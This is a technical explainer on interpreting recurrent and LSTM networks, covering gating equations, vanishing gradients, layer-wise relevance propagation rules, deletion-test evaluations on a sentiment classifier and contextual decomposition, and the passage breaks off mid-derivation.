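# Interpreting recurrent and LSTM networks: input relevance and redesigned architectures

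## How recurrent networks work and two ways of explaining them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, the readings of an engine sensor or a patient's hospital visits, one step at a time. It passes a vector of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The best-known kind is long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). It adds an internal memory and learned gates that control what enters and leaves that memory. When an RNN classifies a sentence or forecasts a river's flow, its output can depend on all the preceding steps, and the output alone does not show which of them mattered. Researchers who want to explain an RNN either analyse the trained network or change the architecture so that some of its parts are interpretable.

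LSTMs once led speech and language processing, but most language models now use the Transformer, an architecture in which every position in a text draws directly on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. In *M²RNN* (2026), Mishra, Tan and colleagues report that LSTMs perform much worse than Transformers on language benchmarks, and argue that this is mainly because an LSTM's state is too small. Some language models still combine recurrence with attention. Qwen3.5, for instance, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026).

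Forecasting and control still use the LSTM itself. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) presents a flood model for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a single-layer LSTM trained on 18,588 river basins. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) reports that operational river forecasting relies mainly on recurrent models, although its own Transformer beat an LSTM retrained on the same data, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.59 against 0.54 (a perfect forecast scores 1). In control, a hidden state can make up for missing or late sensor readings, a use that *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) surveys. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) tests an LSTM on a low-cost four-legged robot's control task. The LSTM kept a steady gait signal of 5.3 cycles per second with up to 320 milliseconds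 of extra sensor delay, while the commands of a network without memory lost most of their amplitude. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) uses an LSTM to control the loader's speed.

### The hidden state and vanishing gradients

A simple RNN computes its hidden state $h_t$ at step $t$ from the current input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

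Here $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, $b$ is a vector of learned biases, and tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same weights at every step. A final layer turns the last hidden state into the output, for example one score per class. Because each hidden state depends on the previous one, we can draw the network as a stack of copies, one for each time step. Training sends the derivative of the error backward through the whole stack.

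The backward pass is where simple RNNs run into trouble. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the effect of an early state on a late one as a product of Jacobians, the matrices that hold the derivatives of one state with respect to the state before it:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

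Each factor combines the recurrent weights $U$ with the slope of the squashing function. If this slope never exceeds $\gamma$ and $U$ stretches every vector by less than $1/\gamma$, every factor shrinks the signal. The influence of step $k$ on step $t$ then decays exponentially with the distance between them, which is called the vanishing gradient. For tanh, $\gamma$ is 1, so in a network with a single unit and a recurrent weight of 0.5, the influence after 20 steps is at most $0.5^{20}$, about one millionth. When the factors stretch the signal instead, the gradient can explode. As a simple remedy, Pascanu and colleagues proposed rescaling the gradient whenever its length passes a threshold.

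Larger weights do not keep the error from vanishing. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber analyzed the logistic sigmoid, whose slope is at most 0.25, so the error shrinks along any path of connections with weights below 4 in absolute value. Raising the weights pushes the sigmoid toward its flat ends, where the slope falls faster than the weights grow. As a result, the network learns from recent inputs and hardly at all from distant ones.

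### The LSTM memory cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started from a linear unit connected to itself with a weight of exactly 1. Its derivative from one step to the next is 1, so an error passes back through it unchanged. They called it the constant error carrousel. By itself the unit is hard to train, because the same incoming weight has to store some inputs and keep out others, and the same outgoing weight has to release the content at some moments and withhold it at others. They therefore added an input gate and an output gate, which are units with values between 0 and 1 that multiply the signal. On artificial tasks, the network learned dependencies spanning more than 1,000 steps.

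The 1997 design had no forget gate, a third gate that scales down old content, and later researchers added one. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, set out the now common version in six equations. With $h_t$ for the hidden state and the usual tanh functions filled in, they read:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
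i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. An LSTM carries two vectors forward: the cell state $c_t$, its internal memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, the part of that memory that the output gate lets through.

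In the fourth equation, old content reaches the new cell state through a multiplication by $f_t$ and an addition, with no squashing function in between. Along this direct path, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_k$ is therefore the product of the forget gates. If they all equal 1, the error reaches every earlier step undiminished. Arras and colleagues call this uniform credit assignment, where the first word of a sentence can count for as much as the last. An LSTM avoids the vanishing gradient only to the extent that its forget gates stay close to 1. With forget gates at 0.9, the product over 50 steps is about 0.005.

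A single cell with small numbers shows the bookkeeping. Suppose that it starts empty ($c_0 = 0$) and that the learned weights happen to produce these values of $z$ and of the gates:

| Step | $z_t$ | $i_t$ | $f_t$ | $c_t$ | $o_t$ | $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.720 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.634 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.771 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

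At step 1 the input gate is almost fully open, and 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 enters the cell. The output gate is nearly shut, so the rest of the network receives only 0.10 × tanh(0.72), about 0.06. At step 2 the input gate lets in only −0.05, while the forget gate keeps 95% of the old value. At step 3 the cell takes in another 0.20 and keeps 90% of what it held, and the output gate opens. After the forget gates have scaled the earlier inputs, the final cell state of 0.771 consists of 0.616 from step 1, −0.045 from step 2 and 0.200 from step 3, so about four fifths of it comes from the input two steps earlier.

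### Why the result is hard to read

That tally treats the gates as fixed, but a real network computes them. The forget gate of 0.95 at step 2 depends on $h_1$, and therefore on the first input. A different first input would have changed the 0.72, how much of that value the cell kept, and how much of the second input entered the cell. Early inputs can therefore also act by changing the effect of later ones. For example, the word "not" may add little to a cell by itself but still reverse the sign of what the cell stores when "good" arrives.

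Multiplication also makes credit hard to divide. At step 1, a signal of 0.80 was multiplied by a gate of 0.90 to give 0.72. Setting either to zero would make the product zero, so the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the 0.72 to credit to each. A weighted sum doesn't have this ambiguity, so Arras and colleagues treat gated products as the harder part of an LSTM to explain.

A practical LSTM may have hundreds of cells, and every gate receives the whole hidden state. Ordinary training does not tie each concept to one cell, so a pattern across many cells can carry information that cannot be read from any single cell.

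### Leaving the network alone or rebuilding it

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed about 400 works and found few on recurrent networks. They sorted those few into two groups. The first aims at "understanding what a RNN model has learned", mainly by feature relevance, which scores how much each input counted for or against an output. The second modifies the network's architecture to give insight into its decisions.

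A post hoc explanation is computed from a trained network without changing it. The survey's main example for RNNs is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output value backward and divides it among the inputs. Researchers can also examine the internal state of an unchanged network. The survey lists a technique that uses short word sequences to find interpretable cells. Afendulev and colleagues studied the internal state more directly in two hybrid language models, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. They prepared two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and an instruction about which language to answer in, then combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from the other. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used the dictionary value from the context that supplied the attention memory and the language from the context that supplied the recurrent state. The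 experiment identifies a function of the recurrent state without scoring any input words.

The survey's examples of redesigned architectures include RETAIN, which puts attention weights on past events; SISTA-RNN, whose weights are also the parameters of a statistical model; and a combination of an RNN with a hidden Markov model.

The survey also uses the label "local explanations", meaning explanations of single decisions, for the group that modifies architectures. This label does not separate the two groups well, since a relevance score also explains a single decision. Whether the network was changed is a clearer distinction, and it has practical consequences. A post hoc method can examine a network already in use but may misdescribe it. A redesigned network must be trained again and may perform differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*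 that built-in interpretability is only a claim until it has passed the same tests as any post hoc method, so users cannot simply trust the readable parts of a redesigned network.

### Two simple relevance scores

Let $f(x)$ be the score that a trained network gives to one class, and $x_i$ a single number in its input. Gradient × input multiplies that number by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

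$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Occlusion sets the number to zero and records the change in the output:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

Networks represent a word as a vector of numbers. To compute a word's relevance, one either sums the gradient × input scores over its vector or occludes the whole vector. Gradient × input needs one forward and one backward pass for the entire sequence. Occlusion needs a new forward pass for each word, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

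Gradient × input and occlusion agree on a plain weighted sum. Applied to the memory cell above, with the gates held fixed and the three values of $z$ as inputs, both return the tally of 0.616, −0.045 and 0.200. They differ when the function is nonlinear. Take $f = \tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, which gives an output of 0.995. The curve is almost flat there, so gradient × input gives only 0.020 and 0.010, while occlusion gives 0.233 and 0.031. Gradient × input therefore scores the first input twice as high as the second, and occlusion scores it more than seven times as high. Neither pair of scores adds up to the output.

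Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this type rests on assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent or what the input should be compared with.

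### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg want it kept strictly separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with none. People cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it, because they would need to understand the network already, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and call for measuring how faithful each one is.

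The usual way to evaluate an explanation is the deletion test, which removes the inputs the explanation ranks as most relevant and measures how much the output changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) applied the test to an LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. They deleted up to three words per sentence and measured the fall in accuracy on sentences that the network had classified correctly. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion guided by occlusion scores 100, gradient × input scored 66. The gap is substantial, but the test favours occlusion, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge, because occlusion computes its scores in nearly the same way as the test.

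Removing words from a sentence also makes it an unusual input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that performance may drop because useful information is gone or because the altered input no longer resembles the training data. Retraining the network on altered inputs reduces the second effect, but it takes considerable computation and means testing a different network from the one being explained. Occlusion can also produce inputs unlike the training data. Arras and colleagues suspect this caused its errors on an arithmetic task, where every training input had two relevant numbers but occlusion left only one.

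The result also depends on the replacement value. Zero conventionally represents a missing word, but it is an ordinary temperature in degrees Celsius, so occluding a temperature sensor with zero on a warm day compares that day with a freezing one.

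## Layer-wise relevance propagation on a sentiment classifier

The film-review classifier in that deletion test is a bidirectional LSTM, made up of one LSTM that reads the sentence from first word to last and another that reads it from last to first. Each word enters as a vector of 60 numbers, and a linear layer turns the two final hidden states into scores for five grades, from very negative to very positive. Li and colleagues had trained the network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains film-review sentences with sentiment labels for both the whole sentences and the phrases inside them. On test sentences, the network picks the correct grade 46.3% of the time and tells positive from negative 82.9% of the time. Because it makes so many errors on the five-grade task, a useful explanation has to account for its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

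*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain this network's predictions. Bach and colleagues had introduced LRP two years earlier for networks without recurrence, such as image classifiers. Those networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so LRP had no rule for the products of gates and signals in an LSTM until the 2017 paper added one.

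### Conservation and the epsilon rule

LRP starts from the score $f_c(x)$ of one class, the target class, and passes it backward as relevance. Each neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons $j$ that feed into it, and each of those adds up what it receives:

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

The total relevance is the same in every layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to $f_c(x)$. Because of this conservation property, we can read a word's relevance as its share of the score, which is not possible in general with gradient × input or occlusion.

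Conservation fixes the total but leaves the shares open. For a linear layer, where $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, the usual choice is the epsilon rule, which divides relevance in proportion to what each input added to the sum:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

If a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and −1, giving it the value 2, and its relevance is 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2. The small constant $\epsilon$, set to 0.001 for this network, matters when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to only 0.1, so without $\epsilon$ the inputs would receive 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance. The constant absorbs a little relevance and some goes to the bias $b_k$, so in practice conservation is approximate. Arras and colleagues also tried spreading the bias's share over the inputs to make conservation exact,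 but this variant did slightly worse in their deletion test.

Activation functions such as tanh pass relevance back unchanged. For the earlier example of $\tanh(2+1)$, LRP therefore divides the output of 0.995 in the ratio 2 to 1, into 0.663 and 0.332. Gradient × input gave only 0.020 and 0.010. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLU units (which output positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero) and max pooling, LRP with $\epsilon = 0$ gives the same result as gradient × input. Arras and colleagues stress that this equivalence does not hold for an LSTM, although others had sometimes stated it as a general fact.

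### Four rules for gated products

Suppose a gate with value $g$ multiplies a signal with value $s$, and their product has relevance $R$. Researchers have tried four ways of dividing $R$ between the gate and the signal. The 2017 paper proposed the signal-take-all rule. Ding and colleagues proposed the proportional rule for machine translation the same year. The absolute rule replaces the values in the proportional rule with their magnitudes, and the half rule divides the relevance equally. The last two columns of the table show the gate's and signal's shares when $g = 0.9$, $s = 0.8$ or $-0.8$, and $R = gs$.

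| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Signal 0.8, $R = 0.72$ | Signal −0.8, $R = -0.72$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R$ | 0 and 0.72 | 0 and −0.72 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | 0.38 and 0.34 | −6.48 and 5.76 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | 0.38 and 0.34 | −0.38 and −0.34 |
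| Half | $0.5R$ | $0.5R$ | 0.36 and 0.36 | −0.36 and −0.36 |

All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation is not enough to choose between them. The proportional rule is clearly flawed because it divides by the sum of the gate and the signal, although the network multiplies them. When a negative signal nearly cancels the gate, the sum is close to zero and both shares become far larger in magnitude than the relevance they came from. Arras and colleagues had to raise the rule's stabilizing constant to 0.2 to keep it numerically stable on the sentiment network, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

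Under the signal-take-all rule, a gate still affects the result through the size of the product. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so it contributes little to the next weighted sum and the epsilon rule gives it little relevance. However, the rule assigns no relevance to inputs for opening or closing the gate. If "not" acts only by closing a gate on a later word, it receives no relevance for doing so. It can still receive relevance through the cell input $z_t$, which also depends on the previous hidden state.

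### The deep Taylor argument

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for the signal-take-all rule based on deep Taylor decomposition. This method treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the values below it. It expands the function around a root point, a nearby point where the function is zero, and uses the first-order terms as the shares of relevance.

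Let $u$ and $v$ be the inputs to the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. The exact relevance function is hard to analyse, so the argument replaces it with a simpler model:

$$\hat{R}(u,v) = \sigma(u)\,\tanh(v)\,C$$

The constant $C$ makes the model agree with the actual relevance at the observed point. Since a sigmoid is never zero, the model is zero only where $v = 0$, and the nearest such point is $(u, 0)$. Expanding around it gives

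$$\hat{R}(u,v) \approx \underbrace{\sigma'(u)\,\tanh(0)\,C\,(u-u)}_{\text{gate: } 0} \;+\; \underbrace{\sigma(u)\,\tanh'(0)\,C\,(v-0)}_{\text{signal: } \sigma(u)\,C\,v}$$

The gate's term is zero, as the rule requires. The signal's term is $\sigma(u)\,C\,v$, but the amount to distribute is $\sigma(u)\,C\tanh(v)$. The first-order term is 8% too large for $v = 0.5$ and more than twice the correct amount for $v = 2$. The rule still gives the signal exactly $R$, so with tanh the derivation supports it only approximately. The match would be exact if the signal used a ReLU or no squashing function. That would be closer to the original setting of deep Taylor decomposition, which *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives for ReLU networks, where the expansion contains only first-order terms.

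In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined deep Taylor decomposition for ReLU networks and concluded that it can justify almost any explanation. The method reduces to a form of gradient × input if the root points are locally constant, but if they may move with the input, a suitable choice of root points can produce any relevances. They also found that commonly used root points often lie outside the region where the expansion is valid. The root point $(u, 0)$ above also moves with the input. Choosing the nearest root is a natural restriction, but the framework does not require it.

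Sixt and Landgraf also cite an earlier finding that randomizing the last layer of an image network does not change the explanations some LRP rules give. This happens because those rules pass relevance back through matrices with only positive entries. The epsilon rule keeps the signs of the contributions, so the result does not carry over directly to the LSTM. Even so, the signal-take-all rule has to be justified mainly by experiments.

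### How relevance travels back through the cell state

With these rules we can follow relevance through an LSTM. At the last step $T$, the output layer passes relevance to the hidden state $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$. The output gate receives none, tanh changes nothing, and everything arrives at the cell state $c_T$. The cell state is a sum of new content, $p_T = i_T z_T$, and old content, $f_T c_{T-1}$, so the epsilon rule applies. For a single cell and with $\epsilon = 0$,

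$$R(p_T) = \frac{p_T}{c_T}R(c_T), \qquad R(c_{T-1}) = \frac{f_T\, c_{T-1}}{c_T}R(c_T)$$

The forget gate receives nothing either, so the whole second share goes to $c_{T-1}$, where the same division happens again. Repeating it back to step $t$ gives

$$R(p_t) = \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big)\; p_t\; \frac{R(c_T)}{c_T}$$

The last factor is the same for every step, so relevance varies over time only with the signed content $p_t$ that the cell took in and the product of all later forget gates.

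Suppose a cell takes in 2, −1 and 0.5 at three successive steps, with a forget gate of 0.9 at every step. The final cell state is 0.81 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.22. If its relevance is also 1.22, the three steps receive 1.62, −0.9 and 0.5. With a forget gate of 0.5, the cell state would be 0.5 and the shares 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so an input of 2 would receive no more relevance than a later input of 0.5. The same product of forget gates scales the gradient along the cell state, so both relevance and gradient fade with distance unless the gates stay close to 1. Relevance fades at the same rate as the cell loses its old content.

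The formula assumes that the cell input $z_t$ depends only on the current word. In the actual network, $z_t$ also depends on the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, so the epsilon rule divides the relevance of $z_t$ between the current word and $h_{t-1}$, and some of it reaches earlier words through $h_{t-1}$. After the backward pass, a word's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its 60 numbers. Like gradient × input, LRP takes one forward and one backward pass.

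The sentiment network provides a partial check on whether fading dominates the result. Arras and colleagues divided each of 1,104 sentences of at least 19 words into ten intervals and added up the absolute relevance in each interval. If fading alone determined the pattern, relevance from the forward LSTM would be concentrated near the end of a sentence and relevance from the backward LSTM near its beginning, so the total would be roughly symmetric. They found this pattern only when explaining the class "neutral". For the other classes, most relevance fell in the second half of the sentence, perhaps because reviewers tend to introduce a film first and judge it at the end.

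### Deleting words from 1,849 sentences

Arras and colleagues compared the four rules with other methods on the 1,849 test sentences that have at least ten words. They computed each word's relevance for the sentence's true class. They removed the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences. They also removed the least relevant words, which mostly count against the true class, from misclassified sentences and recorded how far accuracy rose. The table gives both results on the earlier scale, where random removal scores 0 and occlusion, here the version based on probabilities, scores 100.

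| Method | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half | −3 | 3 |

Contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's forward computation into the contribution of a chosen word or phrase and the contribution of everything else. Its result in the first column is close to that of signal-take-all. Standard deviations in that column reach 16 points, so the differences among the top four methods mean little, but the gap between signal-take-all and the other LRP rules is far too large to dismiss. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues removed up to five words and again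 found the other three rules almost equivalent to random removal.

Occlusion scores words in much the same way as the test does, so it has already tested every possible first deletion before the test begins. Its result is set to 100. LRP reached 97 without testing any deletions, so its result is better evidence than the same number would be for occlusion. A method could score above 100, because occlusion tests words one at a time and can miss pairs of words that matter only together.

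Removing the least relevant words first separates the methods differently. Arras and colleagues explain the gap between the two versions of occlusion by noting that the true class must overtake the wrongly predicted class to correct a mistake, and that a change in probability reflects the scores of all five classes rather than just one. LRP also divides up the score of only one class, which probably explains why signal-take-all, at 49, is close to score-based occlusion, at 50. The squared gradient did worse than random removal because it is never negative, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against a class. Its lowest values belong to words such as "of" and "that", which hardly affect the network.

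The half rule may fail because of the recurrence. At every step, the network multiplies a cell's old content by the forget gate. The half rule sends half of the relevance to the gate each time, even when the gate equals 1 and the cell has forgotten nothing. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the relevance remains on the direct path through the cell state, and the rest has gone to the inputs and biases of the gates. The signal-take-all rule reduces relevance along this path only as much as the network reduced the content. It also did far better than the other three rules on an arithmetic task where the correct relevances are known.

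### Negation and misclassified sentences

The deletion scores show little about how the network combines words, so Arras and colleagues looked at heatmaps, which colour each word by its relevance. In the 2017 heatmaps for the class "very negative", the relevance of a negation depended on what followed it. The "n't" in "don't waste your money" counted against the class, while "n't" and "not" before words such as "worth", "funny" or "good" counted for it. The squared gradient cannot show such a reversal. Over the whole test set, the ten words it ranked as most relevant to "very positive" included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The LRP list included "funnier", "charm" and "excellent", but also "wall" and "screen".

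To study negation more systematically, Arras and colleagues built two- and three-word phrases from words that the network classed as clearly positive, clearly negative or neutral. In 213 phrases like "not good" that the network classed as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for the negative class and the positive word −1.4. The negation therefore supported the classification, and the positive word counted against it. In 347 phrases like "very good", both words supported the class "very positive", but the intensifier had a relevance of only 1.1, compared with 4.5 for the sentiment word. When a phrase contained both a negation and an intensifier, as in "not very good", the negation had 2.74, the positive word −2.00 and the intensifier −0.34, the same sign as the word it strengthened.

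These averages describe only cases where negation worked. The network classed 60% of the negated positive phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive, and the averages include only phrases classed as negative that used the five most reliable negations. The network's predictions show that it had hardly learned to handle negated negative words, as in "not bad", since it still classed 81% of these phrases as negative and 18% as very negative. Arras and colleagues suspect that such phrases are rarer in the training data. They left them out of the heatmaps because there was no successful negation to display.

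Heatmaps of misclassified sentences can suggest what went wrong, and predictions on altered phrases can test the suggested cause. The network classified "it never fails to engage us" as negative, and the heatmap indicated that it had not taken "never" into account. It did register the word in the shorter "never engages us", which it correctly classified as negative. Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong negative sentiment of "fails" had overshadowed the negation. In another case, the network classified a review sentence advising readers to cross a film off their "must-see list" as very positive. The 2017 heatmap showed "must-see list" as evidence against the true class, "very negative". In test phrases, putting "neither" before "a must-see film" changed the prediction, but putting "never" there did not. The network therefore seems to have learned how particular negations behave in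 particular constructions, rather than a general rule.

For this kind of diagnosis, Arras and colleagues recommend explaining the network's predicted class, which they found more informative than explaining the true class. They also warn that an explanation can only be as good as the network. If a poor classifier produces an odd heatmap, the cause may be either the method or the classifier, and the heatmap alone does not show which.

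### LRP for newer recurrent models

The question of how to treat gates has outlived the standard LSTM. According to *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026), one can write xLSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, three recent alternatives to the Transformer, with input and forget gates like those of an LSTM. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, extended LRP to Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2. Its recurrent part computes

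$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ themselves depend on the input. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state survives, much as a forget gate does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues began with gradient × input and looked for the places where it violates conservation. They found three:

- The activation function SiLU computes $x\,\sigma(x)$, so its input passes through a gate that the input itself controls. Gradient × input adds an extra term for the gate. MambaLRP removes the term by treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
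- In the recurrent part, extra terms arise because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. MambaLRP treats all three as constants.
- At the end of each block, Mamba multiplies the output of the recurrent part by a gate. Both factors depend on the same input, so the product behaves like $x^2$, for which gradient × input returns $2x^2$, twice the right total. MambaLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor.

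Treating a multiplier as a constant is another form of the signal-take-all rule, so MambaLRP uses it for the first two and the half rule for the third. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested each choice on the two-class version of the same film-review data. They masked words in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the class score, where a larger area is better. The full method scored 1.978. Removing the correction for the recurrent part lowered the score to 0.577, while removing the correction for SiLU lowered it only to 1.943. Replacing the half rule with signal-take-all for the gate at the end of the block gave 1.577, which is lower than the 1.721 they obtained by leaving the doubled relevance uncorrected.

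This seems to contradict the LSTM results, where the half rule was no better than chance, but the rule was applied differently there. The LSTM experiments used it at every time step, along the path that carries the memory. MambaLRP applies it once per block, outside the recurrence, and uses signal-take-all for the memory itself. Mamba's SiLU gate also differs from an LSTM gate because its value can exceed 1 or be negative, so it does more than let a fraction of the signal through.

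Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this method to examine how far back in a text a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model draws information. They gave it 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had it generate ten more tokens for each. The last few tokens before each prediction were usually the most relevant, but some relevant tokens were thousands of positions back. In one case, earlier dates in the text contributed to the model's choice of 1972 as an album's release year.

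The same choice of rule arises in Transformers, where attention weights multiply the vectors they select. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared signal-take-all LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, with AttnLRP, which gives them half of the relevance. They proved that both are forms of gradient × input on a slightly modified network. They also tested whether the subject of a verb was among the two most relevant tokens when a model chose between the verb's singular and plural forms. For Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP succeeded in 88% of cases and signal-take-all LRP in 69%. For GPT2-XL, AttnLRP succeeded in 78% and signal-take-all LRP in 82%. Arras and colleagues could not explain this reversal, since the two models have largely similar components. The best rule may therefore differ even between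 similar architectures.

Treating gates as constants also misses any influence a token has through changing a gate, even if all the relevances add up to the output. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports that Mamba's gating plays a causal role in its accuracy on retrieval tasks. Whether a token matters for the task is first detectable in the token's representation, and becomes detectable in the gates only in later layers.

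Recent applications differ in how thoroughly they trace relevance through the recurrent part of the model. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, trace it through a recurrent memory that stores the past events of each node in a changing network, such as the contacts in an epidemic. Earlier methods explained only the later stages of these models and so missed long chains of events. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long equipment will last, omits the detailed backward pass through its LSTM. It divides the LSTM's relevance according to the size of the input weights alone, so the division at that layer is the same for every input, regardless of the gates' values.

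Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, applied MambaLRP to an image classifier and compared its relevance maps with records of where people looked. The maps agreed well with human gaze on medical images. On natural images they covered nearly the same regions, but the intensities hardly correlated. Agreement with gaze measures plausibility, but a network may base its decision on parts of an image that people ignore. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) instead tests faithfulness to choose between combinations of LRP rules. It masks the genes that each combination ranks highly in three models of gene activity, and selects the best combination for each architecture.

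## Contextual decomposition of phrases and negations

In phrases like "not good", LRP counted the negation towards the negative class and the positive word against it. Such scores could come from a network that adds a fixed negative value for "not" to a positive value for "good", or from one that treats "not" as neutral and uses it to reverse whatever follows. The two networks would score "not bad" differently, but a score per word does not show which kind we have.

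Suppose a network scores "good" alone at 1, "not" alone at 0 and "not good" at −1, where positive numbers mean positive sentiment. The two words' own scores add up to 1, so combining them contributed −2. A method that gives each word one score has to assign this −2 to individual words. Occlusion adds the full −2 to both. Removing "good" moves the score from −1 to 0, so "good" gets −1 and looks like a negative word, while "not" gets −2. Splitting the −2 equally gives "not" −1 and "good" 0, which makes "good" look neutral. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) make the same point with the phrase "not interesting" in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*.

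Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed scoring the phrase itself. Their method, contextual decomposition, runs a trained LSTM forward as usual and tracks which part of its state comes from a chosen word or phrase. Subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the whole phrase gives the interaction between the parts.

### Splitting every state in two

At each step, contextual decomposition writes the hidden state and the cell state as sums:

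$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The β parts hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the γ parts hold everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. The phrase's contribution to the score for class $c$ is $w_c^\top \beta_T$, where $w_c$ contains the output layer's weights for that class and $T$ is the last step.

Inside a gate, the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state and a bias are simply added, so they are easy to keep apart until the sigmoid or tanh squashes their sum. To divide the squashed value, Murdoch and colleagues add the terms one at a time and record how much each changes the output. Since the result depends on the order, they average over all orders. For two terms, the share of $y_1$ is

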